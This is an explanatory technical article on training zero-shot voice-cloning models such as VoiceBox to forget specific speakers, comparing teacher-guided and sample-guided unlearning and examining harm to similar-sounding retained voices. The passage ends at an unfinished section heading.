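# Training voice-cloning models to forget a speaker, and the effect on similar voices

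## How a model clones a voice from a short clip, and what forgetting a speaker means

Text-to-speech synthesis turns written text into spoken audio. Older synthesizers could speak only in voices that their developers had recorded. A zero-shot synthesizer takes a text and a recording of about three seconds of anybody's speech, called the prompt, and generates audio of the text in that person's voice. "Zero-shot" means that the model needed no training examples of the speaker.

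The same ability lets anyone with a three-second recording of a stranger create speech in that person's voice that the person never spoke. In speaker unlearning, engineers try to change the model so that a clip of a particular person, the forgotten speaker, no longer yields that person's voice. Clips of everyone else, the retained speakers, should work as they did before. Some retained speakers sound like a forgotten one. Spillover is any loss of cloning quality for retained speakers that results from making the model forget someone else.

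Most of the evidence comes from four studies. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, July 2025) introduced the task of forgetting a speaker, using a model named VoiceBox. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, January 2026) studied the task on F5-TTS, and *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, March 2026) studied it on StyleTTS2. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, May 2026) used VoiceBox again to study requests to forget speakers that arrive one after another.

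### Cloning as filling in a gap

VoiceBox is the easiest of these models to understand because it does only one thing. Le, Vyas and colleagues built it at Meta (*Voicebox*, 2023) and trained the English version on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. It works on spectrograms, which are grids of numbers that record how much energy a sound has at each pitch, moment by moment. VoiceBox's spectrograms have 100 columns, or frames, per second and 80 numbers per frame, so a three-second clip is 300 × 80 = 24,000 numbers.

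In training, the network receives an utterance with a stretch blanked out, together with the full transcript, and has to restore the missing audio. The blank covers the whole utterance in 30 percent of cases and between 70 and 100 percent of it in the rest. A speech recogniser aligns the transcript with the audio beforehand, so every frame is labelled with its speech sound.

Suppose the utterance lasts ten seconds and the middle eight are blank. The transcript determines which words go into the gap. The one second of audio left at each end determines nearly everything else, including the speaker's voice, accent and pace, and the hiss of the room. Le and colleagues gave the network no speaker labels, but filling the gap with the wrong voice raises the training error because the result differs from the real recording. Over many examples, the network learns to continue the surrounding voice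 through the gap.

VoiceBox clones a voice by filling in a blank, as it does in training. The software places the prompt first and a blank stretch after it, and supplies a transcript of the prompt followed by the new text. A second, smaller network predicts how long each speech sound should last, which sets the length of the blank. VoiceBox then fills the blank, and a program called a vocoder converts the resulting spectrogram to sound waves.

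VoiceBox has no list of speakers from which an engineer could delete a person, because the speaker's identity comes from the prompt each time. This accounts for most of the difficulty described below.

### Conditional flow matching

An eight-second gap can be filled correctly in more than one way, because the same person could read the same sentence a little faster or stress a different word. A network trained by least squares to predict the missing frames directly would produce a blurred average of all these readings. Le and colleagues note that earlier gap-filling models, which assumed one correct answer, typically handled gaps of up to a second.

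VoiceBox avoids this problem by training with conditional flow matching, in which the network learns to move random noise towards speech. One training step works as follows.

1. Take the spectrogram of a real utterance and call it x₁.
2. Fill a grid of the same size with random numbers from a normal distribution and call it x₀.
3. Pick a number t at random between 0 and 1, and mix the two grids: xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is pure speech.
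4. Work out the velocity, meaning the rate at which the mixture changes as t grows. The path is a straight line, so the velocity is x₁ − x₀ at every t.
5. Give the network the mixture xₜ, the value of t, the aligned text y and the surrounding audio c, and let it output a predicted velocity v(xₜ, t, y, c).
6. Compute the squared error ‖(x₁ − x₀) − v(xₜ, t, y, c)‖² over the blank frames only, and adjust the network's weights to reduce it.

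(The published formulas also contain a very small constant, which these leave out.)

Suppose one cell of the grid has a noise value of −1 and a speech value of 3, and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the time takes the cell from 0 to 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3, the speech value.

In training, the network receives only the mixture, never x₀ and x₁ separately. Many different pairs of noise and speech could have produced the same mixture, and least squares pulls the prediction towards the average velocity over those pairs. This is still averaging, but it does little harm here. Near t = 0 the mixture is almost all noise and fits every plausible reading, so the average velocity points roughly towards the middle of them. As t rises, the mixture comes to resemble one reading, the others become implausible,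 and the average narrows to a single target. Le and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that training on one pair at a time gives the same gradients as training on the averaged velocities would.

To generate speech, the software starts from fresh noise at t = 0, obtains a velocity from the network, moves the grid a small step in that direction, and repeats until t = 1. For a step of size h the simplest rule is

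xₜ₊ₕ = xₜ + h·v(xₜ, t, y, c).

By default, VoiceBox calls the network 32 times per utterance, using a slightly more accurate rule, though Le and colleagues found that fewer than ten calls gave very good speech. The text, the surrounding audio and the starting noise together determine the output.

### Guidance, and speech without a prompt

The surrounding audio does not have to have a strong influence on the output. A technique named classifier-free guidance strengthens it. During training Le and colleagues removed both the text and the surrounding audio from a fifth of the examples, so the same network also learned to predict a velocity v(xₜ, t) for speech in general, with no instructions. At generation time the software computes both predictions and combines them:

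ṽ = (1 + α)·v(xₜ, t, y, c) − α·v(xₜ, t).

The formula can be rearranged as v(xₜ, t, y, c) + α·[v(xₜ, t, y, c) − v(xₜ, t)]. The bracket is the difference that the text and prompt make, and α sets how much of that difference to add. With α = 0 there is no guidance. With α = 0.7, the value that Kim and colleagues used in their 2025 experiments, a cell whose predicted velocity is 4 with the text and prompt and 2 without them moves at 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.4. Guidance requires a second pass through the network at every step. In the NeurIPS version of *Voicebox*, Le and colleagues report that with eight or more network calls, stronger guidance made the output more similar to the prompt's voice, while weaker guidance gave more varied speech.

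VoiceBox can also generate speech without a prompt. If the blank covers the whole utterance, the network has only the text to work from, as it often did in training. It still produces the right words, but no audio fixes the voice, so the voice depends on the starting noise, and a new draw of x₀ gives a new speaker. These voices vary considerably. Le and colleagues trained a speech recogniser only on prompt-free speech from VoiceBox, and with the help of a language model it got 2.6 percent of words wrong on clean real recordings, against 2.2 percent for a recogniser trained on 960 hours of real speech. Training on only a few similar voices would be unlikely to give such a low error rate.

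Text-only generation readily provides random voices, and the first unlearning study builds on it. The voices are random, but they follow the range of voices in the training data, and the sampling doesn't exclude voices that resemble the person the model is supposed to forget.

### Measuring whose voice it is

Whether the output "is" somebody's voice would ideally be a question for human listeners, but thousands of clips need an automatic measure. The usual tool is a speaker verifier, a network trained to tell whether two recordings come from the same person. It converts each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice and, as far as possible, ignores the words. SIM, short for speaker similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings e and e′:

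SIM = (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖).

SIM is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated, and it can be slightly negative. The unlearning studies usually compare the prompt with the output. A good result is a high SIM for retained speakers and a low one for forgotten speakers.

SIM alone would give a good score to a model that answered a forgotten speaker's prompt with noise. The second measure, word error rate (WER), guards against that. It is the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the output, compared with the intended text. A WER of 2.5 means about one wrong word in forty. The recogniser also makes mistakes on real recordings, so they do not score zero. Le and colleagues tested VoiceBox on LibriSpeech, a public collection of read audiobooks, using three-second prompts. Real recordings had a WER of 2.2 and VoiceBox had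 1.9. Synthetic speech can therefore be easier for a machine to transcribe than real speech, and a low WER is weak evidence that the output sounds natural.

Interpreting a SIM of 0.3 requires knowing the scores for recordings of real people. Both VoiceBox unlearning studies measured these on pairs of real LibriSpeech recordings, using the same verifier, WavLM-TDCNN.

| Sample of real recordings | Same speaker | Different speakers |
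|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025, 100 pairs of each kind: mean | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| The same pairs: middle half of scores | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.02 to 0.17 |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026, 200 pairs: range without outliers | 0.46 to 0.90 | −0.05 to 0.32 |

VoiceBox copies voices very well on this scale. Le and colleagues measured a SIM of 0.662 between its output and the prompt, about what two real recordings of one person score in the 2025 sample. Their own real recordings scored higher, 0.754, with the same verifier. The two sets of real recordings presumably scored differently because each team chose its pairs differently, so a difference of a few hundredths may not mean much.

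The 2026 study uses the ends of its ranges as pass marks. Forgetting fails if a forgotten speaker's average SIM is above 0.32, and retention fails if the retained speakers' average is below 0.46. These marks are convenient but lenient. A score of 0.32 is the most that a pair of strangers would ordinarily reach, and the study applies it to an average over many clips. If a forgotten speaker's average were just under 0.32, about half of the individual clips could score above it, closer to the original voice than strangers normally are. The 2025 figures give a stricter standard, under which output truly unrelated to the forgotten speaker should average around 0.09 and mostly stay under 0.17. Both calibrations are small and come from one corpus of people reading books aloud. They also hold only for this verifier, since the one that Lertpetchpun and colleagues use has a default same-speaker threshold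 of 0.86.

### What the model should do after forgetting

Deleting a person's recordings and retraining, the obvious way to make a model forget someone, achieves very little with a zero-shot synthesizer, because the model can copy unseen speakers, people who were never in its training data. Kim and colleagues tried it in 2025, and the retrained model still copied the people whose recordings they had left out. Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute this to the model's general representation of voices, which it learns from all its training speakers together and can use to reconstruct a voice it was never trained on. Lee and colleagues expect deletion to fall short for much the same reason.

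The task therefore has to concern what the model does with a prompt, and the 2025 study defines it that way. Let θ be the original model, and write θ(x, y) for its output given a prompt x and a text y. Divide all speakers into a set F of forgotten speakers and a set R of retained ones. The modified model θ⁻ should satisfy two conditions:

- for a prompt xʳ from any retained speaker r, θ⁻(xʳ, y) ≈ the text y in the voice of r;
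- for a prompt xᶠ from any forgotten speaker f, θ⁻(xᶠ, y) ≈ the text y in a voice other than f's.

So when the model receives a forgotten speaker's prompt, it should say the requested words clearly in someone else's voice, rather than refuse or stay silent.

The second condition is too weak as written, so Kim and colleagues add in words that the substitute voice must not settle into any one style. Their example is a model that has learned to answer a forgotten speaker's prompt with that speaker's voice at a changed pitch. The output is in a different voice, so it satisfies the formula, and SIM might well fall. But the pitch shift is the same every time, so a malicious user who works it out can reverse it with ordinary audio software and recover the original voice. A user can learn to invert any regular relation between prompt and output. If the voice changes at random from one generation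 to the next and has no connection to the prompt, there is no consistent change to reverse.

The other studies follow the same outline but differ in the details. Lertpetchpun and colleagues replace the forgotten voice with that of a randomly chosen retained speaker. They draw their forgotten speakers mainly from the training data because they hypothesize that speakers seen in training are harder to suppress. Kim and colleagues, in the 2026 study, explicitly count unseen speakers among the voices the model can generate, and require that everyone forgotten so far stay forgotten after each new request. Lee and colleagues change the model's internal signals during generation rather than its weights, for both seen and unseen speakers.

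The first condition is hard to meet. If the retained speakers are everyone outside F, they include millions of people whom no researcher has recorded, so training can use only a sample of them. The model also receives no name with the prompt. From a few seconds of sound, it must produce a faithful copy for a retained speaker and a stranger's voice for a forgotten one. When two such speakers sound nearly the same, the two conditions require opposite results from nearly the same input. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the 2025 paper's impact statement, writing that protecting one individual could unintentionally restrict the technology for others with similar voices.

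## Training VoiceBox to answer a forgotten speaker's clip with a random voice

VoiceBox is trained to fill in blanked-out stretches of recordings, with the original audio as the target. That target still works for retained speakers after someone else asks to be forgotten, but the model must stop reproducing the forgotten speaker's voice, so the engineer has to supply a different target for that speaker's recordings. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Both suppressed the forgotten voices, but one considerably damaged the model's ability to reproduce other voices.

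### Why the new answer is hard to supply

Suppose a forgotten speaker has recorded "the cat sat down" and most of the recording is blank. The new target should contain the missing words in a different person's voice. A second person's reading of the sentence isn't a usable target, because VoiceBox's text input has a speech-sound label for every frame (a hundredth of a second), and those labels follow the timing of the first reading. If the forgotten speaker holds the vowel of "cat" for 12 frames and the second reader holds it for 9, the second recording reaches the "t" while the labels still indicate the vowel, and everything after that is misaligned. A network trained on such pairs would learn to produce sounds at the wrong times.

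Kim and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that aligned voice pairs "do not naturally exist". A single substitute reader would be unsuitable anyway, because they wanted the substitute voice to change each time the model generated speech.

### Sample-guided unlearning

Sample-guided unlearning (SGU) avoids the timing problem by using two unrelated recordings whole. Kim and colleagues join a clip of a forgotten speaker end to end with a clip of a randomly chosen retained speaker saying something else, and treat the result as one utterance. They join the frame labels in the same way, so every frame keeps its correct label. They then blank out the retained speaker's entire clip and train the network to restore it.

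If a training example combines four seconds of the forgotten speaker with six seconds of a retained speaker, the network receives the forgotten speaker's four seconds of audio and labels for all ten seconds. It has to fill in the other six seconds in the retained speaker's voice. The retained speaker changes from example to example, so nothing in the forgotten speaker's audio predicts which voice to use. One in five training examples is of this kind, and the rest are ordinary gap-filling on retained speakers.

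All of the retained clip has to be blank. If a second of it remained at the far end, the network could copy the voice from there, as it does for any speaker, and would learn nothing about the forgotten speaker from the example. The blank therefore has audio on only one side, whereas ordinary VoiceBox training often leaves audio on both. Kim and colleagues regard this one-sided context as the main weakness of SGU. They considered putting the blank in the middle of the joined audio, but expected the network to learn unnatural speech patterns from bridging the two speakers' different tempos and rhythms.

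### Teacher-guided unlearning

Teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) uses the original model to generate the missing training target. Without a prompt, VoiceBox generates speech in a random voice but still follows the frame labels. If those labels come from the forgotten speaker's recording, the output has the recording's words and timing in a random voice.

Kim and colleagues start with two identical copies of the trained model, a teacher θ and a student θ⁻. They train only the student.

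1. Take a recording xᶠ of the forgotten speaker, with its frame-aligned text y.
2. Give the teacher y and random noise, but no audio, and let it generate a complete utterance x̄ = θ(y). This takes 32 calls to the network.
3. Blank out part of xᶠ and keep the rest as the surrounding audio cᶠ.
4. Pick t between 0 and 1, take a grid of noise x₀, and mix it with the teacher's utterance: w = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x̄.
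5. Give the student the mixture w, the value of t, the text y and the forgotten speaker's audio cᶠ, and let it predict a velocity v.
6. Compare v with the velocity that leads to the teacher's utterance, over the blank frames, and adjust the student's weights to reduce the error:

L_forget = ‖(x̄ − x₀) − v(w, t, y, cᶠ)‖².

This is the ordinary VoiceBox loss with one substitution: the speech at the end of the path is the teacher's x̄ where it would have been the forgotten speaker's own recording. For retained speakers the loss, L_retain, is the ordinary one with nothing changed. The total is

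L_total = λ·L_retain + (1 − λ)·L_forget, with λ = 0.2.

One cell of the spectrogram makes the effect visible. Let the noise value be 0.2, the teacher's value 1.0 and t = 0.5, and ignore the small constant in the published formula. The mixture is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, and the velocity that the student should predict is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Now suppose that the student is still copying the forgotten voice, which has the value −0.4 in this cell. The straight path from the same noise to that value has a velocity of −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. If the student predicts −0.6, the squared error is (0.8 + 0.6)² = 1.96, and training pushes the prediction up towards 0.8. (A real network receives only the 0.6, not the noise value. To reach −0.4 from there in the remaining half of the time it would have to predict −2.0, and the error would be larger still, at 7.84.)

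The teacher generated x̄ without any of the forgotten speaker's audio, so the audio adds no information about the target beyond what the text gives. The student minimizes its error by ignoring it. Given a forgotten speaker's clip, a perfectly trained student would generate the same kind of speech as the original model does without a clip.

TGU takes longer to train than SGU because the teacher must run a full generation for every forgotten example before the student can train on it. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt both methods for F5-TTS, SGU took 48 hours of training on two graphics cards and TGU took 430.

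### A spread of voices, not their average

The teacher generates a new voice each time, so the same clip of a forgotten speaker is paired with many conflicting targets during training. A model that predicted the target directly by least squares would average them into one blurred voice. Flow matching should instead learn to generate distinct voices, just as it learns to generate different readings of the same sentence.

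A simplified case shows how. Imagine that the teacher's voices have only two possible values in some cell, +1 and −1, and that each occurs half the time. Direct prediction would settle on 0, which belongs to neither voice. In flow matching, the network has to judge from the mixture where the path is heading. If the noise is independent of the voice and follows the standard normal distribution, the odds that a mixture xₜ is on its way to +1 rather than −1 are

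exp(2·xₜ·t / (1 − t)²) to 1.

Suppose the mixture is 0.3. At t = 0.1 the probability of +1 is 52 percent, and the average target is close to 0. At t = 0.5 the probability is 77 percent. At t = 0.8 it is above 99.99 percent, and the predicted velocity leads almost exactly to +1. A path at −0.3 would go to −1 in the same way. Half of all noise draws end at each voice, and none end in between.

A real spectrogram has thousands of cells, and their values change together during generation. As some cells begin to resemble one voice, they make matching values in the others more probable, so the output should be one coherent speaker. This reasoning holds exactly only if the network has learned the velocities perfectly. To check what happens in practice, Kim and colleagues plotted speaker embeddings for eight forgotten and eight retained speakers. With both methods, the embeddings of outputs for forgotten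 speakers were mixed together regardless of whose clip was the prompt. The team's own randomness score, spk-ZRF, also suggested that the voices were random.

### The main experiment

Kim and colleagues trained their own VoiceBox for 500,000 steps on LibriHeavy, a collection of about 50,000 hours of English audiobooks by some 7,000 readers. It copied voices slightly less well than Meta's version. They randomly chose ten readers for the model to forget, excluding those with very little or very much recorded speech. The ten had an average of about 20 minutes of audio each. They set aside about five minutes per person for testing and used the rest for unlearning, which took another 145,000 steps.

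The test prompts were three seconds long and came from a different recording than the one whose text the model had to speak. For retained speakers, the team used the clean test portion of LibriSpeech, which shares no readers with LibriHeavy. The model had therefore not trained on any of the retained speakers in the test, and the results include no scores for the thousands of retained readers it did train on.

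| Model | SIM, forgotten | SIM, retained | WER, forgotten | WER, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Retrained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the other readers | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| KL maximisation | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2 | 5.2 |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
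| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Retraining without the ten readers barely changed how well the model copied them. Fine-tuning, in which the original model trained for another 145,000 steps on everyone else, did little more. The original model copied the ten readers better than it copied the LibriSpeech readers (0.708 against 0.649). Most of that lead remained after retraining (0.687 against 0.643), so it must come mainly from the recordings or the voices themselves, and only slightly from having trained on them.

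TGU lowered the forgotten speakers' SIM to 0.169. Kim and colleagues describe this as close to the scores of real recordings of different people, which is fair but a little generous, because about three quarters of such pairs in their own sample scored lower. A better comparison would have been the SIM between the forgotten speakers' prompts and the speech the original model generates without a prompt. TGU imitates that speech, so it can't be expected to score lower.

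SGU did much worse than TGU on retained speakers. TGU lowered their average SIM from 0.649 to 0.631, a fall of 3 percent, while SGU lowered it to 0.523, a fall of 19 percent. (The paper gives 21 percent, which fits Meta's published score of 0.662, not the score of the model the team modified.) On forgotten speakers SGU did nearly as well as TGU, so the two methods would have scored about equally in a test that left out retained speakers.

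Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the one-sided context in SGU's training examples. That may be part of the cause, but cloning is also one-sided, with a prompt before the blank and nothing after it, so training on one-sided gaps shouldn't by itself make a model worse at cloning. Another possibility is that SGU's examples are too similar to cloning. SGU always trains the network to disregard a voice using a clip on one side and a completely blank stretch on the other, and the network might then disregard retained speakers' prompts too. In TGU, the blank can fall elsewhere in the forgotten speaker's recording. No experiment in the paper distinguishes between these explanations.

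The team also tested the models at every tenth of training. SIM for the ten forgotten speakers fell quickly within the first tenth of the 145,000 steps. SIM for retained speakers also dropped early, and the rest of training was spent raising it again. WER stayed fairly steady throughout.

### Why pushing the model away from a voice fails

Negative gradient and KL maximisation come from earlier work on unlearning in other kinds of models. They train the network to move away from its old output without specifying a new one.

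The negative-gradient method reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forgotten speaker's recordings, so that training increases the error. Squared error has no upper limit. If the right velocity in a cell is 0.8, a prediction of 1.8 has an error of 1 and a prediction of 100.8 has an error of 10,000, and the reversed loss is lower for the second. Speech in a different human voice has a small error and garbled output has a much larger one, so training pushes the network towards garbled output. The loss in TGU has a minimum, where the network produces intelligible speech in a random voice.

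The second method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues trained the student to stay close to the original model on retained speakers and to get as far from it as possible on forgotten ones:

L = λ·KL(θ(xʳ, yʳ) ‖ θ⁻(xʳ, yʳ)) − (1 − λ)·KL(θ(xᶠ, yᶠ) ‖ θ⁻(xᶠ, yᶠ)).

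Because of the minus sign, this loss again has no lower limit. On forgotten speakers' prompts the model had a WER of 47.2, so the recogniser got nearly half of the words wrong. Its SIM of 0.179 was lower than SGU's and would have ranked it second of the six methods on similarity alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to answer forgotten speakers with noise. They suspect that voice and words are entangled in VoiceBox, so that training against one also disturbs the other.

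These baselines were at a disadvantage that the results don't show. The negative-gradient run used only the forgotten speakers' recordings, and its loss had no term to protect other speakers. The team tried four learning rates for each method and kept the smallest, one ten-thousandth of TGU's, which suggests that both baselines were close to breaking down at any higher rate. The experiment shows that the plain versions are unusable here, but a version with a capped reversed loss and a term for retained speakers might do better.

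### Forgetting one, three or ten people

Kim and colleagues repeated the training with one and with three of the ten speakers to see whether forgetting more people does more harm.

| Method and measure | 1 forgotten | 3 forgotten | 10 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGU, SIM retained | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.523 |
| TGU, SIM retained | 0.624 | 0.626 | 0.631 |
| SGU, SIM forgotten | 0.173 | 0.209 | 0.194 |
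| TGU, SIM forgotten | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.169 |

WER ranged from 2.3 to 2.9 across these runs, with no statistically significant differences. SGU appears to harm retained speakers more with each person it forgets, while TGU appears to harm them no more when it forgets ten people than when it forgets one.

The training lengths make this comparison less clear. According to the appendix, Kim and colleagues trained for 145,000 steps in one experiment and 10,000 in the other. The appendix identifies the experiments only by the numbers 1 and 2, which most likely refer to the paper's first two tables of results. The ten-speaker scores are identical in both tables, so it seems that the ten-speaker models trained for 145,000 steps and the one- and three-speaker models for 10,000. If so, the number of speakers and the length of training changed together, and the table can't separate their effects. For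 TGU, the longer training could hide harm to retained speakers, because they recover during the later part of training and the ten-speaker model had about fourteen times as many steps in which to recover.

The team also trained a fresh VoiceBox on LibriTTS, another audiobook collection, and applied TGU for 10,000 steps to make it forget ten speakers. SIM fell from 0.503 to 0.184 for forgotten speakers and from 0.610 to 0.548 for retained ones. The drop for retained speakers is about 10 percent, compared with 3 percent in the main experiment. The different data could account for some of that gap, but the result is consistent with a noticeable loss for retained speakers when a model forgets ten people in 10,000 steps. The appendix and *Demo Overview* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the team's page of audio samples, both give the number of forgotten speakers as ten, though the main text seems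 to give one for the same run. The paper also describes 10,000 steps as 7 percent of the original training, while the demo page gives 2 percent, which is correct for 10,000 out of 500,000.

### The weight on the retained speakers

Anyone who wants to reproduce TGU also needs to check how the loss is weighted. The formula for the total loss gives retained speakers a weight of 0.2 and forgotten speakers a weight of 0.8. According to the appendix, forgotten speakers also make up 20 percent of the training samples, and these two settings can combine in several ways.

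- If the program averages the loss separately over each group and then applies the weights, the forgotten speakers account for 80 percent of the total weight. Each forgotten sample then counts 16 times as much as a retained one.
- If it multiplies each sample's loss by its weight and adds them all up, the two groups have equal weight overall, because 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2.
- If the formula has its two weights the wrong way round, or if 0.2 merely describes the sampling, the forgotten speakers may account for 20 percent or less.

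These shares are calculations from the published settings, and the paper doesn't say which of them applies. The balance between the two terms determines how strongly the training protects retained speakers, so a team that followed the formula literally could get more spillover than Kim and colleagues did while believing it had used the same method. Lee and colleagues report using Kim and colleagues' released code for their F5-TTS experiments, so checking that code should resolve this question and the one about training lengths.

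### Forgetting a speaker the model never heard

Most people who ask for protection will not be in the training data. Kim and colleagues tested this case with a LibriTTS speaker who was not in the LibriHeavy data used to train their model. The original model copied this speaker with a SIM of 0.678. TGU reduced it to 0.186 and SGU to 0.157, so SGU did slightly better this time. Retained speakers had a SIM of 0.630 after TGU and 0.602 after SGU. WER on the forgotten speaker's prompts rose from 5.1 to 5.3 with TGU and 5.5 with SGU, still below the 5.9 measured on real recordings of the speaker.

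Lee and colleagues write that SGU and TGU cannot handle unseen individuals. If this means that the training doesn't work for them, it conflicts with the LibriTTS result. Both methods do need recordings of the person and a new training run before they have any effect, while Lee and colleagues' own method needs a single utterance and no training. The LibriTTS test is weak evidence, since the description of the data suggests that it involved one person, but its result fits the way TGU works. The student learns a response to a kind of prompt, and nothing in the loss depends on whether the original model had trained on the voice.

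### What listeners heard

All the scores so far come from software. Kim and colleagues also asked 25 people, aged 20 to 45 and without expertise in speech technology, to rate the outputs. The participants rated each output's similarity to the prompt from 1 to 5, and its quality compared with the original model's from −3 to 3.

| Source of the speech | Similarity, forgotten | Similarity, retained | Quality, forgotten | Quality, retained |
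|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.44 | 4.47 | 0 | 0 |
| SGU | 1.45 | 3.12 | −0.53 | −0.15 |
| TGU | 1.28 | 4.67 | −0.45 | −0.02 |
| Real recordings | 3.89 | 3.70 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The listeners' judgments matched the verifier's main results. Both methods made forgotten speakers sound like somebody else, and only SGU noticeably changed the retained ones. For forgotten speakers, the listeners also rated both methods about half a point below the original on quality. This loss was not apparent from WER, which changed little because the speech was still intelligible.

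In the bottom row, real recordings of the same person scored lower on similarity than the clones did, 3.70 against 4.47 for retained speakers. This is probably because participants were asked to consider speaking style, acoustic conditions and background noise as well as the voice. VoiceBox copies all of these from the prompt, while a second real recording may differ in any of them. The ratings therefore measure overall resemblance between two clips. TGU scored 4.67 for retained speakers, but the paper's margins for TGU and the original model overlap, so this is no sign that TGU improved the cloning.

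### Guidance strength

The results above are for a guidance strength α of 0.7, which multiplied the influence of the text and prompt by 1.7. Kim and colleagues also tested the TGU model at other settings.

| α | SIM, forgotten | SIM, retained | WER, retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.265 | 0.552 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.198 | 0.583 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.187 | 0.629 | 2.5 |

Without guidance (α = 0), the outputs were closer to the forgotten speakers. Kim and colleagues interpret this as increased reliance on the prompt's audio. But if the model had relied more on prompts in general, similarity should also have risen for the retained speakers, and theirs was at its lowest at this setting. The trained model may instead respond differently to the two kinds of speaker, with guidance exaggerating the difference, which would explain both results. The gap between the two SIM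 scores grows from 0.287 at α = 0 to 0.462 at α = 0.7.

The guidance setting matters for security because it is part of the software that runs the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can change it. Turning guidance off raised the forgotten speakers' average by more than half, to 0.265, which is still far from a recognisable copy. Someone with the weights could also train the model further to bring a voice back, which Kim and colleagues tested as a separate attack.

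### Side effects on other uses of the model

VoiceBox can also repair damaged recordings. If a noise drowns out part of a sentence, the software blanks out that part and the model restores it from the transcript and the clean audio around it. Kim and colleagues took LibriSpeech clips of 4 to 10 seconds and covered half of each with noise ten times as powerful as the speech. The original model's repairs had a SIM of 0.666 and a WER of 2.4, while the TGU model's had a SIM of 0.641 and a WER of 2.5. Similarity fell by about 4 percent, in line with the loss in cloning, and the team regards this as a trade-off for successful forgetting.

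The other test measured the variety of voices in speech generated without a prompt. The team used Fréchet speech distance, which compares the distribution of generated speech with that of real speech; a lower value means the two are closer. The distance between two halves of the real test set was 164.4. The original model scored 170.2 and the TGU model 177.8, so the excess over the real-speech figure more than doubled, from 5.8 to 13.4.

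Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the forgetting of specific speakers. But ten readers out of some 7,000 seem too few to account for it, and TGU isn't meant to change how the model speaks without a prompt. Another possible cause is that the student spends part of its training imitating speech the teacher generated, since a model trained on generated speech can lose some of the range of real speech. The 145,000 additional steps may also have changed the model in ways unrelated to forgetting. Running the same test on the fine-tuned baseline, which had those extra steps but no speakers to forget, would help separate these causes, but the published comparison covers only the original model and the TGU model.

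## What happens to retained speakers who sound like a forgotten one

TGU lowered the retained speakers' average SIM by about 3 percent in the main experiment. Most of those LibriSpeech readers presumably sound nothing like the ten forgotten speakers. If the model had also forgotten one retained reader in a hundred, with their SIM falling from 0.649 to the forgotten speakers' 0.169, the average would have dropped by only 0.005. The average therefore can't show what happens to the few people who sound like a forgotten speaker, and there is good reason to expect that they fare worse than the rest.

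### Why similar voices are at risk

VoiceBox uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that changes its response to a forgotten speaker's clips also changes, to some degree, its response to every other clip. The change should be largest for clips that produce activations similar to those from the forgotten speaker's clips.

A toy model shows why forgetting a speaker changes similar voices more than dissimilar ones. Suppose the network turns a voice clip into a list of numbers e, scaled to length 1, and outputs the single number w · e, where w is a list of weights. Training only on a forgotten speaker's clip, represented by e_f, moves w along e_f, because that is the direction in which the output changes fastest. To lower the output by 1, training subtracts e_f from w. The output for a retained speaker's clip, represented by e_r, then falls by e_r · e_f, the cosine of the angle between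 e_r and e_f. The retained speaker's output changes 65 percent as much as the forgotten speaker's if the cosine is 0.65, and 9 percent as much if it is 0.09.

A real network has many layers and can learn to respond differently to two similar clips, but it needs examples, which the retained speakers' recordings provide. If one of those speakers sounds much like the forgotten one, the retention loss rises as soon as that speaker's copied voice starts to drift, and training corrects it. If none of them does, the loss doesn't determine how far the new behaviour should spread to similar voices. LibriHeavy's 7,000 or so readers probably include someone who sounds fairly close to most voices, which may help TGU spare retained speakers. This can't be the whole explanation, because SGU trains on the same readers.

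Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, worked on a similar problem with faces. Their generator, Arc2Face, receives an embedding of a person's face and draws new pictures of that person, much as VoiceBox receives a clip. They trained it to answer one person's embedding with the face of somebody else, whom they call the anchor. They warn against choosing an anchor who looks too much like the forgotten person, because a smooth network makes almost the same prediction v for both:

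v(c_f) − v(c_a) ≈ J·(c_f − c_a) ≈ 0.

Here c_f and c_a are the inputs for the forgotten person and the anchor, and J is the matrix of rates at which the prediction changes with the input. With such an anchor, training needs to change almost nothing. The same approximation applies to a bystander who looks like the forgotten person. The network's predictions for the two start out almost the same, so training has to make them sharply different.

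When Cancino Estrada and colleagues trained Arc2Face to forget a face without a loss term to protect other faces, the similarity between retained people and their generated pictures fell from 0.734 to 0.410. In another unprotected run that pushed harder against the forgotten face, it fell to 0.229. Those pictures had a similarity of 0.395 to the anchor, the substitute face, so on average they looked more like the anchor than like the people they were meant to show. Adding the protective term brought the similarity to retained people back to about 0.71. These are averages over retained faces in general, so they don't show whether look-alikes recovered as well as everyone else.

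### An invented curve

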